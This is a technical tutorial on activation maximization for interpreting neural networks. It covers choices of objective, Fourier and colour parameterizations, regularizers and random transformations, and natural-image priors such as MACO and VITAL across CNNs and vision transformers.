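# Activation maximization beyond image classes: channels, circuits, transformers and video models

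## What activation maximization does, and what changes beyond class neurons

Activation maximization is a method for studying a trained neural network by searching for an input that makes a chosen part of it respond as strongly as possible. That part, called a *unit*, may be one artificial neuron, a group of neurons or a weighted combination of them, and the strength of its response is its *activation*. If the network takes images, the search produces a picture that a person can use to guess what the unit detects. Many papers call the same procedure feature visualization. It became known through pictures of what an image classifier has learned about a single class, such as "bell pepper", but it can also be applied to units that don't represent classes and to networks that don't take images.

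Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace activation maximization to neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain orientations. They had to try images one at a time, whereas an experimenter with an artificial network can compute exactly how any small change to the input would alter the response.

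### Searching for an input

Write x for the input and a(x) for the unit's activation. The problem is then

x∗ = arg max a(x)

with every weight of the network frozen at its trained value. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step the experimenter computes the gradient of a with respect to x, which for an image is one number per pixel and colour giving how fast the activation would rise if that value rose, and moves the input a little way along it:

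x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a/∂x(t)

Here ε is the step size. Training a network uses the same calculus but changes the weights and keeps the data fixed.

Without a constraint on the input x, activation maximization can fail even for a unit in the first layer. Before any nonlinearity, the unit's activation is w·x + b, so the gradient is w everywhere and gradient ascent increases the activation without limit. If x must have a fixed length ρ, the solution is ρw/‖w‖, an image of the unit's own weights. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced and named the method with this constraint. The activation of a deeper unit has many local maxima, so gradient ascent may not find the highest one, and a *restart* from different noise may produce a different image. For large image networks, fixing the length of x is not enough, because the search still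 tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the unit but means nothing to a viewer. Practical versions therefore add a *regularizer*, a penalty or constraint that discourages such noise.

An easier way to find inputs that a unit responds to is to run a dataset through the network and keep the images with the highest activations, the *top natural examples*. Nguyen and colleagues list the drawbacks. Someone has to test every unit on a large collection of images, which may not include the most informative ones. A photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch. A handful of photographs also doesn't, by itself, describe what the unit detects. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that optimization separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. That is mostly right, though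 some of what appears in an optimized image comes from the starting noise or the regularizer.

Natural examples come from the kind of data the network processes in use, and they show moderate responses as well as extreme ones, but they can miss some of what a unit responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a unit whose nine top images all contained dog faces, although it also responded to flowers on a blanket. The optimized images partly showed this other response, which the top nine didn't show at all. It is sensible to use both methods, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues recommend in *Zoom In* (2020), because optimized images show what causes the unit to respond and dataset examples can show signs of a second kind of stimulus.

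### Convolutional layers

Most of the early work used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer takes in a stack of grids and produces another stack. At the entrance there are three grids, for red, green and blue; deeper inside there may be hundreds. Each grid is a *channel*, or feature map. To compute output channel j at position p, the layer lays a small window of weights, a *kernel*, over each input channel around p, then multiplies and adds:

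h_j(p) = max(0, b_j + Σ_i Σ_d K_ij(d) · g_i(p + d))

The g_i are the input channels, d runs over the offsets in the window, and K_ij is the kernel from input channel i to output channel j. Taking the maximum with zero sets negative values to zero. The layer uses the same kernels at every position, so each channel acts as one detector applied across the whole image.

The network that Yosinski and colleagues studied has 256 channels in its fifth convolutional layer, each a 13-by-13 grid of neurons. An experimenter can maximize a single neuron (h_j at one position) or a whole channel (the sum of h_j over all 169 positions). Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from maximizing whole channels.

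A neuron's *receptive field* is the part of the input that can affect it. With 3-by-3 kernels, a neuron in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels and a neuron in the second on 5 by 5. Layers that shrink the grid make the receptive field grow faster. The optimized image for a single early neuron is therefore a small patch, because the gradient is zero everywhere else.

A layer's weights form a four-dimensional array, with two dimensions for relative position, one for input channels and one for output channels. The weights connecting one input channel to one output channel form a small grid of numbers. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) displays these grids as images. Interpreting a grid requires knowing what the two channels detect.

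### Transformer blocks

A transformer handles its input as a sequence of *tokens*, each represented by one vector. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed it for translation, with pieces of text as tokens (*Attention Is All You Need*, 2017). Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues applied it to images with few changes (*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, 2020). They cut the image into square patches, map each patch linearly to a vector and add a learned code for its position. A 224×224-pixel image cut into 16×16-pixel patches gives 196 tokens, and the model adds one more, whose final vector feeds the classifier. Video transformers can treat small blocks of video the same way.

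The model then passes these vectors through a series of blocks, each with two parts. *Attention* moves information between tokens. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The block compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens by dot product, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and gives the token the weighted average of the values:

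Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. Several *heads* do this in parallel with their own matrices. The *feed-forward layer* then processes each token separately: it expands the vector into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinearity and projects back down. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, has 12 blocks, 12 heads in each, vectors of 768 numbers and feed-forward hidden layers of 3,072.

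Both parts add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from it through a linear map and writes to it by addition. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would therefore leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the architecture gives no reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. Such a coordinate, taken across all tokens, is still customarily called a transformer's "channel". The hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer are a better-justified choice of unit, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately and they can't be rotated in the same way without changing the model's behaviour.

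Vaswani and colleagues also point out that attention connects any two positions in one step, whereas convolutions need more layers as the distance grows. A unit early in a vision transformer can therefore respond to patches anywhere in the image, so its optimized picture is not confined to a small receptive field.

### Circuits, polysemantic units and sparse features

Olah and colleagues define a *circuit* as a subgraph of a network, made up of units and the weights between them, that computes a given unit or behaviour. Their standard example comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier that *Feature Visualization* calls GoogLeNet. One of its early layers has channels that respond to curves in particular orientations. These channels take input from earlier, cruder curve detectors through 5-by-5 kernels. The kernel from a detector of the same orientation has positive weights along the curve,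 while kernels from detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights there. A reader can infer from these weights that the network detects a long curve as a chain of short ones, each roughly tangent to it, but only if they already know that both channels detect curves.

This sort of reading gets much harder when a unit is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated patterns. Channel 55 of the InceptionV1 layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. They explain this by *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A layer with n neurons can have only n exactly perpendicular *directions* (weighted combinations of its channels) but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so it can store the extra features if few of them occur at once.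 In InceptionV1, they traced a fairly clean car detector whose signal was spread, in the next layer, over neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Superposition probably doesn't fully explain polysemantic units, because *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports evidence that they can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons.

If the meaningful directions do not line up with neurons, one can train a second network to find them. A *sparse autoencoder* takes a layer's activation vector h, maps it to a much wider vector f of which only a few entries are active for any input, and reconstructs h from f. A typical training loss is

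‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_k |f_k|

where ĥ is the reconstruction and λ sets how strongly the loss favours sparsity. Each entry of f is a *sparse feature*. A *transcoder* has the same form but learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. For activation maximization, a sparse feature is simply another a(x): run the network up to the layer, apply the encoder and follow the gradient back. Whether sparse features deserve the trust that some researchers place in them is less clear. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) carries its warning in the title, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists among its unsettled questions whether sparsity is a good proxy for interpretability at all.

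### From hidden units to classes and back

Activation maximization began with hidden units. Erhan and colleagues applied it to networks trained without labels, on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. They ran nine restarts per unit and were surprised that most ended in roughly the same pattern. On patches 20 pixels wide the restarts no longer agreed, and they suspected that the first result had depended on simple data. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to classes in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, using a network trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. They maximized a class score minus a penalty on the squared size of the image. For the score they used the *logit*, the value before the network turns scores into probabilities, because a search can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores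 of other classes. Supervised training also made the method easier to apply, since the labels identified which neuron to maximize.

Yosinski and colleagues returned to the network's internal layers in 2015, using stronger regularizers to produce images for channels at every convolutional layer. One channel in the fifth layer responded to human, cat and lion faces, although ImageNet has no face class. In 2017, *Feature Visualization*, in the online journal Distill, combined a different way of representing the image with small random shifts, rotations and rescalings, and its appendix covered every channel of GoogLeNet. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use a similar method and extend it to the channels of a vision transformer, summing each channel's activation over all tokens. They describe most earlier work as centred on output neurons,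 but although the class pictures are better known, the 2015 and 2017 studies had already visualized internal channels.

### Working without a label

The experimenter knows beforehand what a class neuron should respond to. If the image for "bell pepper" contains nothing like a pepper, either the search has failed or the network has learned something odd. Yosinski and colleagues report that one could guess the class from a set of optimized images in nearly every case, which is an informal test. No such test exists for their face channel, because it has no predefined label. The experimenters named it a "face detector" after looking at the images and watching the channel respond to a webcam. Names chosen this way can be incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues mention a hidden unit for television screens whose optimized images showed that it also responds to the people on the screens. Checking a name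 requires outside evidence, such as experiments in which people use the images to predict the unit's responses.

A class label also tells a viewer how different-looking images are related. Close-ups of dogs and dogs in profile look quite different, but both are dogs, so a viewer who sees one can imagine the other. The patterns that activate a hidden unit may have nothing in common, so a single optimized image gives no sign of the patterns it leaves out. *Feature Visualization* found cats, foxes and cars for channel 55 of mixed4e by optimizing several images together, with an extra term that made them differ from one another.

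A class logit is an output that people use, whereas a hidden channel affects the output only through its connections. Even a perfect picture of what excites the channel therefore explains at most half of its role, and the rest is what later layers compute from it. Voss and colleagues compare optimized images to the variable names that an engineer assigns while reverse-engineering a compiled program. The comparison is apt, and it also suggests how a mistake about one unit can spread to the interpretation of others. Olah and colleagues note that if two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 connections that cannot be considered individually.

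The search itself runs into problems when the input is not an image. Gradient steps assume that the input can change by a small amount, which works for pixels but not for words, because no token lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". A search can adjust the vectors that represent the tokens, but most of the vectors it passes through don't correspond to any text. Video allows small steps but adds time, and an optimized clip with incoherent motion is hard to interpret because the incoherence may come from the search or from the model. Nguyen and colleagues describe a case where it came from the model. Clips optimized for an activity-recognition network came out as sets of unrelated frames, and shuffling the frames of real videos left the network's top label largely unchanged.

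## Setting up the optimization: target, image parameters and penalties

To apply the formula x∗ = arg max a(x), the experimenter has to choose the exact number to maximize, the variables that describe the image, and the penalties and random changes that keep the search away from noise. These choices affect the picture enough that a reader who doesn't know them can easily misread it.

### Choosing the target

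Take a convolutional layer with P positions, and let h_j(p) be the response of channel j at position p. The common targets are:

| Target | Quantity to maximize | Usual effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | h_j(p) at one position | One copy of the pattern, inside the neuron's receptive field |
| Channel mean | (1/P) Σ_p h_j(p) | Copies of the pattern all over the image |
| Squared norm of a channel | Σ_p h_j(p)² | Copies that grow fastest where the channel already responds |
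| Whole layer | Σ_j Σ_p h_j(p)² | A mixture of patterns from many channels |
| Direction v | Σ_p v · h(p), where h(p) lists all channels at p | A blend of what the weighted channels respond to |

*Native Objectives*, part of the documentation for the activation maximization library Lucent, gives the channel mean as the default target. For a single neuron, the library uses the centre of the grid unless the user picks another position.

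Maximizing the channel mean produces tiling, in which the channel's pattern repeats across the image. A channel is the same detector at every position, so each extra copy of the pattern raises the mean, and optimization fills the image with as many copies as fit. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) describes the same effect in terms of pixels. Every pixel has several of the channel's neurons centred close to it, so every part of the image matters.

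Tiling therefore comes mostly from the choice of target. Zhu and Cangelosi found repetitive tiling in the middle and deep layers of MobileNet, a small image classifier, and suggested that it may help the network handle changes in pose and scale. But they maximized whole channels, which should produce tiling in almost any convolutional network, so the tiling is weak evidence about MobileNet. Maximizing one neuron is an easy way to check whether a channel detects, say, a single eye or a texture made of eyes.

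*Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (Kobayashi and Shouno, 2020) compared maximizing a channel's central neuron with maximizing the channel's mean activation in ResNet34, a 34-layer classifier. Images for the central neuron resembled the average of the photograph patches that excited it. Images for the channel mean looked better but varied with the experimental conditions. The runs started from a blank image and lasted only 31 steps, so the comparison may not hold for longer runs with stronger regularizers.

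A picture optimized for a single neuron doesn't show which areas of the image matter to the neuron and which hardly affect it. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* addresses this by giving every pixel an opacity. At each step, the program lays the image over a new random background and multiplies the target by one minus the mean opacity. The areas that hardly affect the neuron then become transparent.

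Summing over positions and averaging over them have the same maxima, but on a 13-by-13 grid, switching from the sum to the mean weakens the target 169-fold relative to a fixed penalty. Squaring the activations has a larger effect. The gradient of Σ_p h_j(p)² is Σ_p 2h_j(p) · ∂h_j(p)/∂x, which weights each position by its current response, so early chance variation in the noise can determine where the pattern forms. If activations can be negative, as they can before the nonlinearity, squaring also rewards strong negative responses, and the picture may show the opposite of what excites the unit. DeepDream uses the squared target for a whole layer to make hallucinatory images. This target gives a general impression of the layer but reveals little about any one channel.

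### Directions and sparse features

An experimenter can study a combination of channels by using a direction as the target. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions sometimes looked interpretable too, but less often than single neurons.

A more deliberate choice is a *concept activation vector*. The experimenter collects a layer's activations for images with and without some concept, trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and uses its weight vector v as the direction. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, maximize

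f(x) · v / ‖f(x)‖

where f(x) is the layer's activation vector and v has length one. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. To see why the division matters, take a layer with two channels and v = (1, 0). Activations of (10, 30) give a dot product of 10 and activations of (5, 1) give only 5, although the first vector consists mostly of the other channel. The cosines are 0.32 and 0.98. The cosine asks for the direction in a pure form, but it ignores strength: (0.5, 0.1) scores 0.98 as well.

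Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained such classifiers for 148 concepts in ResNet50, with 50 positive and 50 negative images each, and got an average accuracy of 81%. They then trained a second set on images that the first had wrongly accepted, so that no training image contained the concept. These classifiers still reached 74%. The optimized image for the "car" direction contained vegetation and stretches of road. Subtracting the part that this direction shared with its counterpart from the second set made the vegetation and road much fainter. Experimenters name a direction after the concept they were looking for, and an optimized image is a useful check on whether the classifier found it.

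Sparse features can be hard to optimize if each has a hard on/off gate, because the gate's gradient is zero and doesn't show how to change the image. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, used a sparse autoencoder with such gates to study a network that classifies microscope images of neurons. During the search, they replaced the hard gate with a smooth S-shaped function. Ordinary channels have a milder version of the problem, because max(0, ·) passes no gradient where the channel is off. If the starting noise doesn't activate the channel anywhere, the search can't begin. Maximizing the value before the nonlinearity avoids this.

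### Logits and probabilities

For a class, the experimenter can maximize either the logit z_k or the probability that the softmax function computes from all the logits:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a classifier has two classes. An image that gives the target class a logit of 2 and the other class a logit of −5 has a target probability of 0.999. An image with logits of 10 and 9 has a target probability of 0.73. The first image therefore scores higher when the objective is probability, even though the second contains far more evidence for the target class.

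The gradient makes this worse. With two classes,

∂p_1/∂x = p_1(1 − p_1) · (∂z_1/∂x − ∂z_2/∂x)

The bracket weights removing the rival and adding the target equally. The factor in front is about 0.2 when p_1 is 0.73 but below 0.001 when p_1 is 0.999, so plain gradient ascent almost stops at the first image, with the logit still at 2. Maximizing log p_1 instead removes the factor p_1 but leaves 1 − p_1, the factor that shrinks here.

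Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found in *Feature Visualization* that optimizing logits gave better-looking images than optimizing class probabilities, and that a logarithmic reformulation didn't seem to improve on raw probabilities. They were unsure whether probabilities did worse because the search can lower the other classes' logits or because it is hard to optimize through the softmax. The algebra suggests that both contribute. Attention weights, unlike hidden channels, also come from a softmax, so a search on an attention weight can succeed unhelpfully by lowering the competing scores.

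### Pixels, frequencies and colours

Optimizing pixel values directly tends to fill the image with fine, high-frequency noise. *Feature Visualization* attributes part of this noise to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, each of which adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient. Most recent work instead optimizes Fourier coefficients, which describe the image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies make up broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies make up fine detail.

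The change of variables does nothing by itself. Write x = Uz, where z holds the coefficients and U is an orthonormal inverse Fourier transform, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles. If g is the gradient with respect to the pixels, the gradient with respect to z is Uᵀg. One step of plain gradient ascent moves z to z + ηUᵀg, where η is the step size, and the image becomes

U(z + ηUᵀg) = x + ηUUᵀg = x + ηg

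Plain gradient ascent on unscaled frequency coefficients takes the same step as gradient ascent on pixels, except that the transform's normalization can change the overall step size. Zhu and Cangelosi write that optimizing unscaled coefficients "inherently suppresses high-frequency artifacts", but this can't be right for the algorithm they give, which uses plain gradient ascent. The smoothness of their images more likely comes from the random shifts, rotations and rescalings in the same algorithm.

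The benefit comes from scaling the coefficients by frequency. Suppose the gradient is 1 on a low frequency and 3 on a high one, and the step size is 0.1. Plain ascent moves the image by (0.1, 0.3), so the high frequency grows three times as fast. Multiplying the high-frequency coefficient by 1/10 before building the image reduces the gradient on that coefficient from 3 to 0.3. The coefficient then moves by 0.03, and a tenth of that reaches the image, which moves by (0.1, 0.003). The scale applies twice, first to the gradient on the coefficient and then to the coefficient's contribution to the image.

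Most papers use Adam, an optimizer that divides each variable's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so its first step has roughly the same length in every variable. In the example, that step would move the image by (0.1, 0.1) with unscaled coefficients and by (0.1, 0.01) with scaled ones. So with Adam an unscaled Fourier transform does make a difference, though in this example a smaller one than the scaling. When Adam acts on pixels, its first step moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, which tends to favour high frequencies.

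*Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) gives a full recipe. Its subject is a kind of network in which learned routers send each token to different modules, and the targets are the routers' decisions. The image is

x = sigmoid(F⁻¹(W · Aθ))

Here θ holds the variables, F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, and the sigmoid function keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The scale W is 1/max(ω_x, ω_y, 1/224), where ω_x and ω_y are the horizontal and vertical frequencies. For an image 224 pixels wide, W falls from 224 at the lowest frequency to 2 at the highest, a ratio of 112. With plain gradient ascent, the highest-frequency component would change about 12,500 times more slowly than the lowest for the same pixel-space gradient; with Adam, the ratio would be closer to 112.

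The matrix A handles colour. Red, green and blue values rise and fall together in photographs, so a search that treats them separately easily produces garish colours. The first column of A, (0.26, 0.27, 0.27), changes brightness. The second, (0.09, 0.00, −0.09), trades red against blue, and the third, (0.02, −0.05, 0.03), trades green against magenta. The brightness column is about 3.6 times as long as the second and 7.5 times as long as the third, so the search changes brightness most easily. *Feature Visualization* derives such a matrix by measuring the correlations between colours in the training images.

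It isn't clear whether scaling changes where the search ends up or only how fast it gets there. Rescaling the variables doesn't move the maxima, as *Feature Visualization* points out, but it changes which starting points lead to which maximum. In that paper's experiments, ordinary ascent kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that it was only slow, but scaling also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns with every other regularizer turned off. The distinction hardly matters in a run of a few thousand steps, because the slow frequencies don't have time to catch up.

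Removing variables is a firmer constraint. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies activation maximization to a model that predicts brain responses, and one target is the fusiform face area, which responds to faces. Optimizing at 64 pixels, then 128, then 256, instead of starting at full resolution, raised the ratio of the target's predicted response to the mean of the other regions from 3.59 to 13.33. Adding colour reduced quality because it tripled the number of variables, and the extra ones went into high-frequency texture that drove the target without looking like a face. The main results therefore use greyscale images at 64 pixels, a setting chosen for faithfulness rather than the highest activation.

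### Penalties and random transformations

Even with good variables, most searches add penalties. *SALVE* (2025), which visualizes sparse features in a convolutional classifier and a vision transformer, optimizes pixels directly and maximizes

a(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)

The squared norm ‖x‖² stops the search from raising the activation by pushing pixels to extreme values. A sigmoid also prevents this by making such values impossible. The *total variation*, TV(x), penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels to reduce noise. In *SALVE* it is the sum over pixels of √(d_v² + d_h²), where d_v and d_h are the vertical and horizontal differences. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* sums the squared differences instead.

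The two versions treat edges differently. A sharp jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty in either version. A gradual ramp over ten pixel steps adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 in the first version but only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 in the second, so squared differences favor blurred edges. Noise that alternates between 0 and 1 for ten steps adds 10 in both. Blurring the image after each optimization step also weakens real edges along with the noise because, as *Feature Visualization* explains, it amounts to penalizing higher frequencies more heavily. A bilateral filter, which smooths areas but preserves edges, is slightly better. No value of λ suits every unit, because a penalty that is mild for one channel may overwhelm another whose activations are ten times smaller.

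Random transformations rely on the idea that a real pattern should still excite the unit after a small shift or rotation. At every step, the program shifts the image by a few pixels (*jitter*), rotates it slightly and rescales it before running the network. Over many steps, this maximizes the average activation across such changes. Jitter is particularly effective against checkerboards. A pattern that repeats every two pixels reverses when it moves by one pixel, so its contributions to the gradient tend to cancel, while a shape twenty pixels wide hardly changes. Rotation and rescaling similarly suppress details that depend on an exact angle or size. *SALVE* and *Feature Visualization* both pad the image by 16 pixels first and crop it afterwards to keep edge artifacts out of the image.

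The ranges shouldn't be too wide, because a unit that detects lines at one angle would lose its pattern under large rotations. Park and colleagues rotate by up to 15 degrees, but they had trained their network on randomly rotated cells, for which orientation means little.

*Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* adds a random colour shift and random noise to every pixel. The noise starts strong and falls steadily to zero by the last step. Large shapes survive noise better than fine detail, so they settle first. Some penalties depend on the kind of image. Park and colleagues penalize the sum of absolute pixel values because their microscope images have dark backgrounds. They also clip pixels to the network's normal input range. Stronger constraints, such as fixing the strength of every frequency or searching through a diffusion model, produce more natural pictures but may add content that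 comes from the constraint rather than the network.

### Step count and restarts

Running the search for longer doesn't always improve the image. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualizes channels and sparse features in a diffusion model, tests step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1 and runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. The smallest step size made no real progress in 100 or 200 steps. With 0.05 or 0.1, the search converged by step 100, and continuing to 1,000 or 2,000 steps added visible high-frequency artifacts. For one channel, which showed hills and trees, 1,000 steps of size 0.01 also gave a coherent picture. The paper's default is 100 steps of size 0.05. The 100-step figure is probably specific to this setup, because the sweep covered only two units for each method and other recent papers run for 1,000 steps or more with different regularizers.

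Some experimenters stop at convergence. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) does this for a network that counts bacterial colonies, producing eight images for each channel. But convergence is an unreliable criterion, since the activation can keep rising slowly while the image gets worse. It is safer to fix the number of steps after trying a few units, save intermediate images, and use the same number for every unit. Choosing the best-looking step separately for each unit would let the experimenter's expectations influence the result.

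Restarts show how much of the image depends on the starting noise. Park and colleagues also vary the settings, combining three random starts, four frequency scales and four amounts of jitter to make 48 images for each feature. An element that appears in nearly all of them probably reflects the feature, whereas one that appears only with weak jitter is suspect. Keeping every restart is better than keeping only the image with the highest activation, which may simply be the noisiest. Restarts are less informative when every run begins from the same image. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) maximizes the predicted response of small volumes of brain tissue. It starts from uniform grey, so repeated runs would differ only through the random transformations.

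### The complete procedure

A reasonable baseline for one channel of an image classifier, with settings close to those in recent papers, is:

1. Freeze the network and choose the target, for example the channel's mean before the nonlinearity.
2. Draw random Fourier coefficients with a standard deviation of 0.01.
3. Multiply each coefficient by 1/frequency, mix the colours with the matrix A, apply the inverse Fourier transform, and pass the result through a sigmoid.
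4. Pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 8, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, and crop it to the network's input size.
5. Run the network and compute the target minus any penalties.
6. Compute the gradient with respect to the coefficients and update them with Adam, using a step size of 0.05.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 about 2,000 times, saving an image every few hundred steps.
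8. Build the final image without the random transformations and record its activation.
9. Restart from step 2 at least twice more with new noise.

Published settings vary a good deal around this baseline:

| Source | Target | Variables | Transformations and penalties | Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Cangelosi | Class logits and channels | Unscaled Fourier coefficients | Jitter, rescaling, rotation | 1,000 steps |
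| *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* | Routing decisions | Scaled Fourier coefficients, decorrelated colours | 6-pixel jitter, 10° rotation, 10% rescaling, colour shift, fading noise, total variation | Adam, step size 0.001, 2,048 steps |
| *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* | Predicted brain response | Fourier coefficients | Random crops, 5° rotation | Adam, step size 0.01, 2,500 steps |
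| *SALVE* | Sparse features | Pixels | 8-pixel jitter, rescaling, rotation, squared norm, total variation | Gradient ascent, fixed number of steps |
| Park and colleagues | Mean of a sparse feature | Scaled Fourier coefficients | 4- to 16-pixel jitter, 15° rotation, 10% rescaling, penalties on coefficients and pixels | Adam, step size falling from 40, 2,048 steps |

The step sizes range from 0.001 to 40 because they apply to different variables on different scales. An experimenter who takes a step size from one paper and the image parameters from another will probably have to retune the step size.

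## Keeping the optimized image close to natural images

The baseline procedure gives readable pictures for the convolutional networks of the mid-2010s, but it often gives noise or repeated fragments for deeper networks and vision transformers. To find the cause, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, maximized each of the 1,000 ImageNet logits of a vision transformer ten times, using scaled Fourier coefficients. The resulting images had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. Images optimized for older networks such as VGG didn't have this excess, and adding more random transformations didn't remove it.

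Fel and colleagues suspect that scaling by frequency stops working once a network is deep enough. This is plausible because the scaling only slows the growth of high frequencies, so strong enough gradients can still fill the image with fine noise.

Training shapes a network's responses only to images like those in its training data. The set of all possible pixel grids is far larger, and it usually contains images that activate a unit more strongly than any photograph does. A better optimizer can get closer to these images and so produce a worse picture. The stronger remedies add an *image prior*, a model or statistic of natural images that constrains the optimized image.

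### MACO: fixing the strength of every frequency

Each Fourier coefficient of an image is a complex number r·e^(iφ). The magnitude r gives the strength of one wave, and the phase φ determines where its crests fall. Magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO), the method of Fel and colleagues, fixes every magnitude and searches over the phases:

1. Average the magnitude of each coefficient over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet. This gives r, which serves for every unit.
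2. Choose starting phases φ and build the image x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)).
3. Take random crops, on average a quarter of the image, and add a little random noise.
4. Compute the unit's activation and its gradient with respect to φ, and update φ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 256 steps in the published experiments.

In one dimension, a single wave contributes r·cos(ωp + φ) at position p. This value stays between −r and r however large the gradient is and however long the search runs, so high frequencies can't become stronger than they are in an average photograph. The search can still produce sharp edges by adjusting the phases so that many waves line up. Fel and colleagues chose to optimize phase because people recognize objects mainly by phase.

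Fixing the magnitudes is a weak prior. An image with average magnitudes and random phases looks like cloudy noise and contains no objects, so any object that emerges comes from the search. But the fixed magnitudes also give every image the same amount of fine detail, so if the unit responds to a clear sky, the excess detail still appears somewhere in the image. MACO partly hides it with a transparency map, which adds up the pixel gradients over the whole run and fades out the areas where they were small.

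In an experiment on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, removing parts of MACO raised the activation but made the images less natural. Naturalness was measured with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by their statistics in a network's feature space; a lower value means they are more alike. Full MACO reached a logit of 5.12 and an FID of 211. Without the crops and the transparency map, the logit rose to 8.18 and the FID to 299. Removing the noise as well raised them to 11.7 and 324. The scaled Fourier baseline, with its usual transformations, did worse than full MACO on both measures, with a logit of 3.22 and an FID of 259.

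MACO has done less well in later tests, partly because of the units chosen. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) found the six units that contributed most to a prediction and used MACO to maximize their summed activation. ResNet-50 assigned the original class to 92% of the resulting images, but a vision transformer did so for only 11%. When six sparse features replaced the ordinary units, the transformer's figure rose to 99%.

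### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimizes an image to produce the same distribution of activations inside the network as a set of real images, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. For a class, the real images are random members of that class. For a hidden unit, they are the patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

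For each reference image, the method records the activations of each channel at a few layers and sorts them from smallest to largest. It then averages the sorted lists across the images to get a template for each channel. At every step, it sorts the optimized image's activations in the same way and penalizes the squared difference between each one and the template value of the same rank. Small penalties on total variation and on the squared norm remove leftover noise.

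Suppose a channel has four positions and the template (0, 0, 1, 3). The optimized image currently gives (0, 5, 6, 4), with copies of the pattern at three positions. The matching assigns the targets (0, 1, 3, 0) to the four positions. The gradient therefore reduces the strongest copy to a normal level, nearly removes the second and removes the weakest completely, whereas maximizing the channel's mean would strengthen all three.

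Sorting discards position, so the template sets how much of a pattern the image should contain but not where the pattern should appear. This may be why VITAL has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements, a weakness that Görgün and colleagues acknowledge in all the methods they tested.

Matching every channel would also copy irrelevant content. If a unit detects beaks and most birds in the reference set stand on grass, channels that respond to grass are active too. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. The scores come from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which works backwards from the target unit, dividing its activation among the earlier activations that contributed to it. A grass channel that contributes nothing to the beak unit gets a score near zero, so it has almost no effect on the matching.

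Görgün and colleagues gave class images back to the network that they had come from and also to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. The table gives the percentage that each model assigned to the right class:

| Network | Fourier baseline: same network / CLIP | MACO: same network / CLIP | VITAL: same network / CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21 / 7 | 29 / 13 | 99.9 / 67 |
| DenseNet121 | 16 / 5 | 9 / 9 | 99.9 / 59 |
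| ConvNeXt | 60 / 3 | 66 / 7 | 99.97 / 64 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25 / 2 | 44 / 4 | 99.8 / 68 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17 / 10 | 25 / 18 | 89.6 / 56 |

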